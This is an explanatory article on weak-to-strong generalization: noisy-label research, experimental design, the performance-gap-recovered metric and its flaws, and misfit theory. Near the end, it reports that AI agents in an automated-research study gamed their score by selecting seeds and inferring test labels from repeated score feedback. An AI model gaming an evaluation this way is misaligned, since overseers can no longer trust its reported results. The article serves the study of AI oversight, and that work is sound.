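# Weak-to-strong generalization: training strong models on imperfect supervision

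## Why strong models may have to learn from weaker supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the flawed labels of a less capable model and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study how people could train AI systems whose work is too advanced for people to judge. This problem was hard to study directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model is the weak supervisor, its predictions on examples outside its own training set are the weak labels, and the larger model that learns from those labels is the strong student.

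### How human judgement enters training

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. Each example usually has a label. A hard label is a single answer, such as "correct" or "incorrect", while a soft label spreads probability over the answers, such as 80% on "correct" and 20% on "incorrect".

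In classification, the gap between a model's predictions and the labels is usually measured with the cross-entropy loss. With a hard label, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labelled answer, so it is about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%. With a soft label, the loss is the average of this quantity over all possible answers, weighted by the label's probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce the loss.

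Assistants such as ChatGPT are further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues call RLHF very effective as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

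The worry is that human evaluators won't be able to judge what strong models produce. Suppose an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably determine whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run, or check the assistant's answers to questions about it. Reviewers would still submit ratings, though. A tired reviewer might approve the program because it runs and looks tidy, and a reward model trained on such ratings has no independent information about whether the program is correct or safe. This example is a thought experiment about superhuman models, not a measurement of how often human raters fail, but the same problem can arise with less capable models when an output takes more time or effort to check than the rater can give.

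### Copying the labels or using them as a pointer

A student that learns from a flawed supervisor would seem likely to acquire the same flaws, because the loss is lowest when the student reproduces every weak label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and therefore be exactly as accurate.

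One reason for optimism is that a strong model may already have learned much of what it needs in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code follows the instructions behind it. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model can already work out the trainer wants, rather than teach it how to judge code. Researchers call this elicitation. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes the hope as generalization according to the supervisor's "underlying intent".

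A strong model with a weak supervisor is like a radiologist given a stack of X-rays that a patient has sorted, with plenty of mistakes, into "broken" and "not broken". The radiologist can still tell which question the patient wants answered, and will answer it better than the patient could. But the radiologist assumes that the patient wants the truth. Someone else could learn the patient's habits, such as calling every blurry picture broken, and predict his sorting very accurately. Nothing in the cross-entropy loss favours the radiologist's reading of the task. Which reading the strong model adopts depends on what it learned in pretraining and on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

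### Why random errors average out and systematic errors do not

Take a supervisor that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 80% of them right. Suppose first that its errors are random: whatever the review, there is a 20% chance that the label comes out wrong. Among the favourable reviews, about 80 in 100 will then carry the label "favourable". The student can't tell from the text which reviews got a wrong label, so the best it can do is to give all of them the same probability *p* of being favourable. Its average loss is

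−[0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. The student therefore leans towards "favourable" for every one of these reviews, and once it has to commit to an answer it is right every time. Labels with 80% accuracy have produced a student with 100% accuracy. This does take enough data. If the student had a single label for a given kind of review, that label would mislead it 20% of the time. With five labels the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and with eleven about 1.2%.

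Now suppose that the supervisor reads plain reviews perfectly but misreads all praise phrased as a negation ("never a dull moment"), which makes up a fifth of the reviews. The labels are again 80% accurate. But every label in this group is "unfavourable", so the loss is smallest at *p* = 0, and the student learns the mistake and becomes more confident in it with more data.

A pretrained student, however, may already be good at telling whether a review is favourable. The true rule, which labels reviews on that basis alone, agrees with 80% of the labels. The copying rule, "favourable, unless the praise is a negation", agrees with all of them. The labels therefore favour the copying rule, and more of the same labels will never reverse that. The student may still learn the true rule if pretraining has made it easy to learn and fine-tuning stops before the student picks up the exception. Any student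 that learns from enough labels can average out random errors, but getting past a systematic error takes something that the labels don't contain.

Burns and colleagues compared the effects of weak supervisors' errors and random errors in a simple setting. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. The weak supervisors used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could in principle reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. These students improved little on their supervisors, and they agreed with the weak labels considerably more often than the supervisors were right, which suggests that they had learned the errors. The researchers then replaced the weak labels with correct ones and flipped these at random until their accuracy matched that of the weak labels.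 Students trained on the randomly flipped labels were much more accurate than the labels.

A third variant randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips. It averaged away the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, as we would expect from the film-review example. Training linear classifiers on fixed features is very different from fine-tuning a whole language model, but the experiment shows that the accuracy of a set of labels doesn't determine how much a student can gain from them.

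### Earlier work on noisy labels

Researchers had met these two kinds of error long before 2023, because real datasets contain many mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. It also emphasizes that deep networks are flexible enough to memorize wrong labels, and then do badly on new data.

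Most of the methods in that literature assume that the chance of each labeling error depends only on an example's true class. They describe the noise by a table of probabilities *T*<sub>ij</sub>, the chance that an example whose true class is *i* receives the label *j*. The table can reflect that annotators confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish, but it gives every dog the same chance of being labeled a cat. Models of instance-dependent noise let that chance vary with the example, so that a blurry photograph of a small dog is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one of a large dog.

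Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested whether label errors depend only on the class. If they do, nobody can predict which individual examples will have a wrong label, so any network that tries to predict held-out noisy labels has a minimum error. For Clothing1M, a collection of a million labelled clothing images in 14 classes, they calculated a minimum of about 38%. But a standard image network trained on half of the images predicted the noisy labels of the other half with an error of only 16%, which it could do only by learning where the annotators go wrong. Chen and colleagues calculated that, if errors depended only on the class, the probability of such a result would be below 1 in 10<sup>21250</sup>. That figure is unreliable because it treats an estimated table of how often each class is mislabelled as another as exact, but a gap of 22 percentage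 points is hard to explain by estimation error.

They then created instance-dependent noise in sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. They took the images that were hardest for a network to classify and gave each the label of the class the network most confused it with. At equal noise levels, networks fitted these wrong labels more easily than random ones, and their accuracy on clean test images peaked much lower. Discarding the mislabelled images would not fully repair the damage, because when errors cluster near the boundary between two classes, even a perfect filter removes the examples that show where the boundary is.

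A weak model's labeling errors come from what it can't do, so they fall on particular kinds of examples. Burns and colleagues describe these errors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

### Students that outdo their teachers

Self-training is another precursor. A teacher model learns from labelled data and then labels a pool of unlabelled data, and a student learns from both. The teacher's labels are called pseudolabels. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) started with a teacher that reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, and used it to label images from a pool of 300 million. A larger student reached 87.6%. That student became the next teacher, and two more rounds raised accuracy to 88.1% and then 88.4%. The larger network reached only 85.5% when trained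 without pseudolabels, so size alone explains little of the gain.

A student that exactly matches its teacher's soft pseudolabels has nothing more to learn from them. Xie and colleagues made matching harder by distorting the student's images and randomly switching off parts of its network, while the teacher had labelled clean images with its whole network. In an experiment with a smaller model, the teacher scored 84.0%, the student 85.1%, and a student trained without these disturbances on the unlabelled images 84.3%. With fewer unlabelled images, the undisturbed student did no better than its teacher (83.2% against 83.3%). Most of the student's gain over its teacher therefore came from training it to give the same answers under harder conditions. All the students also trained on ImageNet's correct labels.

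Knowledge distillation began with the opposite aim, which was to pass the behaviour of a large, accurate teacher to a small student that needs less compute to run, usually through soft labels. According to *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), a full distribution over the answers gives the student a richer signal than a single hard label. The paper also raises the concern that a student trained to imitate its teacher may not be able to surpass it by much. Its remedy is to mix the correct labels into the teacher's predictions during training, which an overseer who doesn't have those labels can't do.

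Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, gave up on compression and trained students with the same architecture as their teachers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network made errors on 18.25% of the test images. An identical student that learned only from this network's outputs made errors on 16.95%. The student did slightly worse, at 17.68%, when it learned from the true labels as well. (They got further gains by averaging several generations of students, though *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later reported that an average over independently trained networks does better still.)

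They also tried weaker teachers, which makes their work similar to the later experiments. When a small network with an error of 30.05% taught a much better architecture, the student's error was 24.93%. The same architecture reached 17.69% when trained on true labels, so the weak teacher held it back. The best of the four weaker teachers had an error of 19.08%, and its student reached 16.79%, which was better than training on true labels.

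Burns and colleagues distinguish their work from this similar result of five years earlier, partly because the students had access to ground truth, meaning the correct labels. Some of the students learned from teacher outputs alone, but the teachers labelled the same images they had trained on, and Furlanello and colleagues remark that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. The outputs were therefore right nearly every time, and even a teacher with an error of 30% on new images was hardly a weak supervisor on these. Furlanello and colleagues' language-model results also suggest that the students needed correct labels. Those teachers were far from fitting the training text perfectly, and the students succeeded only when they got the true labels too.

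### What was new in 2023

Burns and colleagues gave the student a harder task but a better starting point. Their supervisors label examples they were not trained on, so the labels contain a weak model's real mistakes, and the student never sees the correct answers. The gap between supervisor and student is also far wider than in the earlier work. Their models span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and they compare the improvement they want to going from a third-grade supervisor to a twelfth-grade student. The students of Furlanello and Xie started from random weights and had to learn the task from the labels, whereas Burns and colleagues use large pretrained language models, which may already be able to do much of the task. In nearly every setting they tried, the students outperformed their supervisors, although plain fine-tuning still left them well short of what the same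 models achieve with correct labels.

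## Running a weak-to-strong experiment and measuring the result

A weak-to-strong experiment needs a dataset with correct labels, a small pretrained model and a larger one. Burns and colleagues set out the procedure in December 2023, and others have kept to it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three training runs: one for the supervisor, one for the student and one for a ceiling to compare the student against. Researchers then usually reduce the three test scores to a single ratio, which is easy to misread.

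### From a labelled dataset to three scores

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They set aside a test set and divided the other examples into two halves. Examples that share a question or a passage always went into the same half.
2. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the correct labels.
3. The supervisor labelled the second half, which it had never seen. The researchers kept its probabilities, so these are soft labels.
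4. They fine-tuned the large model, the strong student, on the second half with the supervisor's labels only.
5. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. The score of this model is the strong ceiling.
6. They tested all three models against the correct answers in the test set.

Because of the split in the first step, the weak labels contain the supervisor's real mistakes rather than answers it memorized in training. Keeping related examples in the same half serves the same purpose. If one question about a passage were in the first half and another in the second, the supervisor would label the second question using what it learned from the first.

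Steps 5 and 6 use correct labels that a future overseer wouldn't have. This is legitimate as long as those labels are used only to measure the student and never influence its training. The rule is easiest to break when deciding how long to train. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on a separate validation set, measured against the supervisor's weak labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, did the same and listed the four sets of data this requires: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, another with weak labels to decide when to stop, and one with correct labels for the final test.

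The 2023 experiments used only models from the GPT-4 family. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and none had any training beyond pretraining. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 are not in this series, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a different model comparable to GPT-2.

The researchers paired small and large models across the whole range so they could see how the result changes as the gap in size widens. This takes many training runs. For seven model sizes, the script that Burns and colleagues released trains seven models on correct labels and 28 students on supervisors' labels, all for one dataset and one random seed (the number that sets random choices in training, such as the order of examples). To save work, the script uses each model trained on correct labels as both the ceiling for its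 own size and the supervisor for larger students. The ceiling model therefore learns from the supervisor's half of the data, while the student learns from the other half.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

The language tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into a binary classification task. For instance, they split a multiple-choice question into several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model must mark each pair as correct or incorrect. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. To make a language model classify, they replaced its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that has two outputs.

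In the chess task, the model reads a game's moves as text, up to the puzzle position, and has to write the best next move. Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles from lichess.org to train supervisors, another 50,000 to train students and 5,000 for testing. Each weak label is a hard label, which gives the supervisor's most probable move but not its probability. Guessing scores far below 50% because most positions allow many legal moves.

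The third task is reward modelling for ChatGPT. Each example is a conversation with two candidate replies, and the correct label is whichever reply a human labeller preferred. The model gives each reply a score *s*, and the probability that the second reply is the better one is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%. The student trains on the supervisor's probability as a soft label. Burns and colleagues measured how often a model agrees with the human labeller, but they didn't use these reward models to train an assistant. The data are OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't repeat this part of the study exactly.

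The number of passes through the training data also varied: two for the language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modelling. The researchers used early stopping only for the language tasks. The three sets of results may therefore differ partly because the students trained on the weak labels for different lengths of time, and not only because the tasks are different.

### The performance gap recovered

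An improvement of five points means little without knowing how much improvement was possible. Burns and colleagues therefore divide the student's gain by the whole distance between supervisor and ceiling, and call the result the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that is no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

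Their smallest experiment shows how the ratio behaves. They ran it to answer an objection to the language results, that the pretraining data may have included very similar questions with answers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used two DINO models, one built on the ResNet-50 architecture and one on the more powerful ViT-B/8. DINO models learn from images without labels, so they had never been trained on a classification task. AlexNet labeled 40,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the researchers kept the other 10,000 for testing. They left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features that these models compute.

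| DINO model | Supervisor (AlexNet) | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

For ViT-B/8, the student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, which gives 41.5%. ResNet-50 gained only 4.1 points, but no more than 7.1 were available, so its PGR is higher. (The rounded scores in the table give 57.7%; the researchers report 57.8%.)

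ViT-B/8 is the better choice for anyone who needs an accurate image classifier, because it got more images right and gained more over AlexNet. Its lower PGR means that training on AlexNet's labels achieved a smaller share of the gain the model could have made over AlexNet. PGR alone doesn't show accuracy or the size of the gain. It can fall while the student improves if, as the ceiling rises, the possible gain grows proportionally more than the actual gain.

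### What plain fine-tuning recovered

Burns and colleagues first tried naive fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no correction for label errors. Nearly all the students beat their supervisors, but the share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

Results were best on the language tasks, where students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisors were very weak and the students had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because a larger student generally has a higher ceiling and must gain more points just to keep the same PGR.

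The figure that people usually quote from the paper is that GPT-4 recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, however, Burns and colleagues give a median of about 25%. This is the widest gap they tested, so it is the closest they came to the situation that motivates the research. (An added confidence loss raised that median to nearly 80%.)

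On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose substantially with larger ones and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, because the students' accuracy flattened out while the ceiling kept rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and students of every size end up at 30%. If the ceiling is 45% for a medium-sized student and 80% for a large one, PGR drops from 40% to 17%. Training a series of intermediate-sized models, with each one labeling data for the next larger one, reduced this problem.

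Reward modelling had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. PGR stayed low even with larger students.

Burns and colleagues leave open why results differed between the language tasks and reward modelling. They suggest that pretrained models may not represent the comparison of two replies as clearly as they represent the sentiment of a review, for example. If so, the weak labels would have less existing knowledge to draw out. In support of this, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The weak result on reward modelling is especially important because it is the only one of the three tasks that is itself a step in training assistants. The 2023 version of the paper concludes that RLHF "will likely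 scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. The 2024 conference version uses "may" instead, which fits the evidence better, since the study never trained an assistant and had no human supervisors.

### How the ratio goes wrong

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close together. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling 72% and the student 71%, PGR is 50%, but a one-point error in the student's score would move it to 0% or 100%. Errors of this size are normal even with 1,000 test questions, where the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 1.4 points at about 70% accuracy. An example command in the instructions for OpenAI's code uses 100 test questions, which is fine for trying out the script but gives a standard error of 4.6 points.

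Wider gaps also magnify errors, though less. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Its ceiling was 0.898, so the supervisor must have scored about 0.686, about 21 points lower. Dividing 0.009 by this gap gives the reported 0.042, so the PGR's stated uncertainty appears to include only the student's error and treat the other two scores as exact. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the supervisor and ceiling scores also come from one or a few training runs.

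When the ceiling is low, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, so a small change in accuracy produces a large change in PGR. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the ceilings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, range from 7.4% to 12.6%. Even if the supervisor solved no problems, one point of accuracy would be worth about 8 points of PGR at the higher ceiling and over 13 at the lower one. Even at the higher ceiling, a student with a perfect PGR would solve only about one problem in eight.

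PGR stops making sense when the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 72%, the ceiling 70% and the student 69%, the student is the worst of the three, yet its PGR is (69 − 72) / (70 − 72) = 150%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats PGR as invalid in such cases and prints a dash. The plotting code released with the 2023 paper also leaves these cases out, then takes the median of the rest. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means selecting results by a noisy measurement. When the supervisor and ceiling are really equal, which pairs stay in is random, and the remaining pairs have tiny gaps and erratic PGRs.

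When the ceiling is above the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student did worse than the supervisor. Negative values were rare in the 2023 results, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found students below their supervisors in 11 of 19 tests on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificially damaged images. In these tests, the supervisor had learned from a different kind of image than the ones it labelled for the student. Graphs that start at zero, or averages that drop the negative cases, would hide such results.

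### A ceiling that is not a limit

The ceiling is the score the strong model reached with one training recipe and one set of correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe it as corresponding intuitively to everything the strong model knows about a task, but a poor recipe lowers the ceiling and makes the student look better. If a supervisor scores 60%, a student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 50%. If more careful training raised the ceiling to 85%, the same student's PGR would be only 40%.

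In the 2023 experiments, the researchers adjusted the training settings of their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, to keep GPT-4 and most of the datasets untouched for a fair final test. The settings may therefore not have suited the largest models. This could have affected the results, although nobody can tell from the published scores by how much. Poor settings would probably hold back the student as well as the ceiling model, so the error in PGR could go either way.

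The number of correct labels used to train the ceiling model also affects PGR. In the ImageNet experiment, the classifiers had only 40,000 training images. If more labelled images lifted the ResNet-50 ceiling from 63.7% to 70%, the same student's PGR would fall from 57.8% to about 31%. The ceiling model should get the same number of examples as the student if the goal is to isolate the damage from wrong labels, but a larger and better dataset gives a better estimate of what the model can do.

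Students can also exceed the ceiling. If a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 70% and the student 72%, the PGR is 120%. This may happen because soft labels can contain more information about each example than a single correct answer does.

A change in method can also change the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that the extra training on conversation text improved both the reward models that learned from weak labels and those that learned from human preferences, so they gave the ceiling models the same training before calculating the new PGR. If they had kept the old ceiling, part of a general improvement in the models would have looked like an improvement in weak-to-strong learning.

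### What a median leaves out

The language results above are medians over 22 datasets. If students recovered 60% of the gap on twelve datasets and nothing on the other ten, the median would still be 60%. Burns and colleagues also show a graph for every dataset, and the results vary a lot. On some datasets, larger models eventually do worse even with correct labels. For confidentiality, the graphs identify the datasets only by numbers in a random order, so readers can't tell which tasks went badly, which makes it hard to learn what the failures have in common.

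EleutherAI's results also varied widely between datasets. The group reported leaving out four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect. It also cut off points with extremely low PGRs in one of its graphs comparing alternative methods. Readers would need the underlying scores to tell whether these points are real failures or result from a tiny gap between supervisor and ceiling, in which case they deserve little attention.

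Averaging the PGRs wouldn't solve the problem, because a single dataset with a tiny gap can dominate the average. Suppose a student loses 2 points on a task with a gap of 2 and gains 10 on a task with a gap of 20. The PGRs are −100% and 50%, which average to −25% even though the student gained 8 points overall. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 8/22, or 36%. This pooled figure is more stable than the average PGR, but it gives more weight to tasks with wide gaps.

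PGRs also depend on the underlying measure. Burns and colleagues use accuracy, while EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A student that ranks the examples well but sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place has a high AUC and a low accuracy. PGRs from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

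### Was the training worth it?

PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with the same model before fine-tuning. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the "zero-shot" result for a model of the same size, meaning its result without any fine-tuning on puzzles. Models in the GPT-4 family can solve some puzzles zero-shot because their pretraining data includes chess games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, which is well above the level of a casual player. The larger models solve more puzzles this way.

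Such a student can still have a respectable PGR. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and a large model solves 50% with no fine-tuning and 80% after training on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels instead lowers the large model's score from 50% to 44%. The PGR is 24/60, or 40%, but only because the model was already better than its supervisor before fine-tuning.

The language tasks raise a similar question, at least for the largest models. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues prompted the models for answers directly, either with instructions alone or with five solved examples. Most sizes did poorly, but the largest did much better, and with five correctly labelled examples they came close to fine-tuning on many tasks. When the five examples had weak labels, the largest students did about as well as naive fine-tuning or better. So for these models, a good prompt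 could close some of the gap without any fine-tuning. Comparisons of this kind should use a carefully developed prompt, since a careless one makes training look more useful than it is. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared its trained students with a zero-shot baseline that used a highly optimized prompt.

There is a second alternative to weak labels. Somebody needed correct labels to train the supervisor, and could have used them to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a measure for this comparison, which it abbreviates as OPR:

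OPR = error of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labelled set / error of the student.

"Error" here means excess risk, roughly the expected error beyond what no model could avoid. An OPR above 1 means the weak labels led to a better model than direct training would have. If the OPR is below 1, skipping the supervisor and training directly would have produced a better model with fewer resources.

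OpenAI's released code trains the ceiling model on the same half of the data as the supervisor. A student with a PGR below 100% therefore performs worse than the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's data. This matters to someone who wants a better classifier today, for whom weak labels make most sense when correct labels are scarce and unlabelled examples are plentiful. It doesn't weaken the experiment as an analogy for human oversight, because the supervisor's training represents what a person has learned over a lifetime, which nobody can give a model as a labelled dataset.

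### PGR as a target

A PGR is most trustworthy when nobody has tried to maximize it on the same test set. Burns and colleagues write that they checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

Wen and colleagues ran into a more extreme version of the problem. They had AI agents search for better ways to train a student, and let them submit predictions and see the resulting PGR as often as they liked. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the test answers from the score. On a task with two possible answers, changing one prediction raises the PGR if the new answer is right and lowers it if the new answer is wrong. With 1,000 test examples and a gap of 20 points,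 one change moves the PGR by half a percentage point, which is easy to see if the score is reported to enough decimal places.

Human researchers are unlikely to steal test labels one at a time, but picking the best of several seeds is an easy mistake to make, and it inflates the result in the same way. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method found this way on entirely new datasets. A second test set with a different kind of example isn't always enough, because on their mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on separate, harder test sets.

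### What to report beside PGR

A paper should report four scores for each dataset before any ratio: the supervisor's, the student's before fine-tuning (with a good prompt), the student's after fine-tuning, and the ceiling. Readers can then calculate the PGR, see whether the gap between supervisor and ceiling was wide enough for the PGR to be meaningful, and check whether fine-tuning helped. If the aim is practical, the paper should also report the score of the strong model trained directly on the labelled examples used to train the supervisor.

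The uncertainty estimate should cover the whole PGR ratio. One way to calculate it is to repeat all the training runs with several seeds, randomly resample the existing test questions, and recalculate the PGR each time. Using the same questions for all the models accounts for the way a hard sample lowers all their scores together. According to OpenAI's instructions for its code, it gives results similar to the paper's when run with large gaps in model size and multiple seeds. If the uncertainty range for the PGR runs from below 0 to above 100%, it is better to report the gain in percentage points.

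A summary over many datasets should state how many had negative PGRs, how many the researchers excluded, and under what rule. Readers also need to know how many correct labels the researchers used to train the ceiling model and whether they tuned its training as carefully as the student's. It also helps to know how often they checked the test scores before choosing a method, because a PGR from the first check on a new dataset is better evidence for the method than a higher PGR from the hundredth.

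## Predicting when the student will beat its supervisor

When a student and its supervisor answer the same yes-or-no questions, any difference in their accuracy comes from the questions they disagree on, where exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10% of the questions and the student is right on 80% of those, the student is right on 8% of all questions where the supervisor is wrong, and wrong on 2% where the supervisor is right, so its accuracy is 6 percentage points higher. The student's lead in percentage points therefore can't exceed the percentage of questions they disagree on.

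Anyone can count how often the student and its supervisor disagree without knowing the right answers. Predicting how often the student is right in those cases is harder, because the weak labels don't contain that information. The same labels could have come from a supervisor that was always right, and then every disagreement would be the student's mistake. Any theory that predicts a gain must therefore assume something about the student or the data, and its prediction is only as reliable as that assumption.

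### Misfit as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks in which a model predicts a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. They measure how far apart two functions *f* and *g* are by the average squared difference between their outputs:

*d*(*f*, *g*) = average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over the inputs *x*.

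A model's error is its *d* from the truth. The misfit is the *d* between the trained student and its supervisor.

In their setting, the student's pretrained representation stays fixed, and fine-tuning picks one function from a class, typically the linear functions of that representation. The class has to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It also has to contain the truth, and fine-tuning has to find the member of the class closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor. Under these conditions,

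student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof is a piece of school geometry. Picture each function as a point, with *W* for the supervisor, *S* for the student and *T* for the truth, so that *d* is the square of the straight-line distance between two points. The class is a region that contains *S* and *T* but usually not *W*, and *S* is the point of the region nearest to *W*. Because the region is convex, it contains the whole line from *S* to *T*. If the angle at *S* between the lines to *W* and *T* were smaller than 90°, a short step from *S* towards *T* would lead to a point nearer to *W*, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and in such a triangle the square of the side opposite *S* is at least the sum of the other two squares:

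*d*(*W*, *T*) ≥ *d*(*S*, *T*) + *d*(*S*, *W*).

Moving the misfit *d*(*S*, *W*) to the other side gives the theorem.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12. The student's error is then at most 0.18. If the class consists of all linear functions of the representation, the angle at *S* is 90° and the student's error is exactly 0.18. In that case, the misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can't express, and the student inherits only the rest.

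Without the assumptions that the class is convex and contains the truth, we know only that *S* lies √0.12 ≈ 0.35 from *W*, and that *W* lies √0.30 ≈ 0.55 from *T*. The distance from *S* to *T* could be anything between 0.20 and 0.89, which means an error between 0.04 and 0.80. With the assumptions, the upper limit on the error falls from 0.80 to 0.18.

If a student's function class contains the supervisor's function, the student has no misfit and therefore gains nothing over the supervisor. The linear students that Burns and colleagues trained on SciQ were close to this case, which helps explain why they improved so little.

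More misfit isn't always better. An untrained student with random outputs has a large misfit but hasn't learned the task. The theorem covers only the student that fits the weak labels as closely as its class allows, so it doesn't strictly apply to a student whose training is stopped early. It also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole neural network, because the functions a network can compute don't generally form a convex class. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex classes in small simulations, by adding a nonlinear function after the linear layer, and found that the gain still tracked the misfit.

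### When the truth lies outside the class

A real model can rarely represent the truth exactly. Let ε be the error of the best function in the student's class. Charikar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited weak labels,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor's error) + 2√(ε*a*),

where *a* is the *d* between the student and that best function. In the example above, take ε = 0.01, a thirtieth of the supervisor's error. The geometry allows *a* to be as large as 0.30, and the upper limit rises from 0.18 to 0.42. That is worse than the supervisor's 0.30, so the guarantee of a gain is gone. The penalty is this large because it grows with the square root of ε. Training on a finite sample adds another penalty, which shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so it takes sixteen times as many labels to halve it.

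For a linear class, the same geometry gives a narrower range. The gain lies between misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) and misfit + 2√(ε × misfit), which in the example is between 0.05 and 0.19. The gain is uncertain because the student can't express some of the supervisor's mistakes or some of what the supervisor gets right, and both omissions increase the misfit. Omitting the mistakes helps the student, but omitting correct information hurts it.

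In their main simulation, Charikar and colleagues used a two-layer network to supervise an eight-layer one, and the student's gain over its supervisor was about equal to the misfit. They then deliberately produced the worst case by swapping the two networks, which made the student worse than its supervisor by about the misfit. They got the same reversal without a swap by cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The small network then learned the better representation and the large student did worse than its supervisor, so the number of layers alone didn't determine which model was the strong one.

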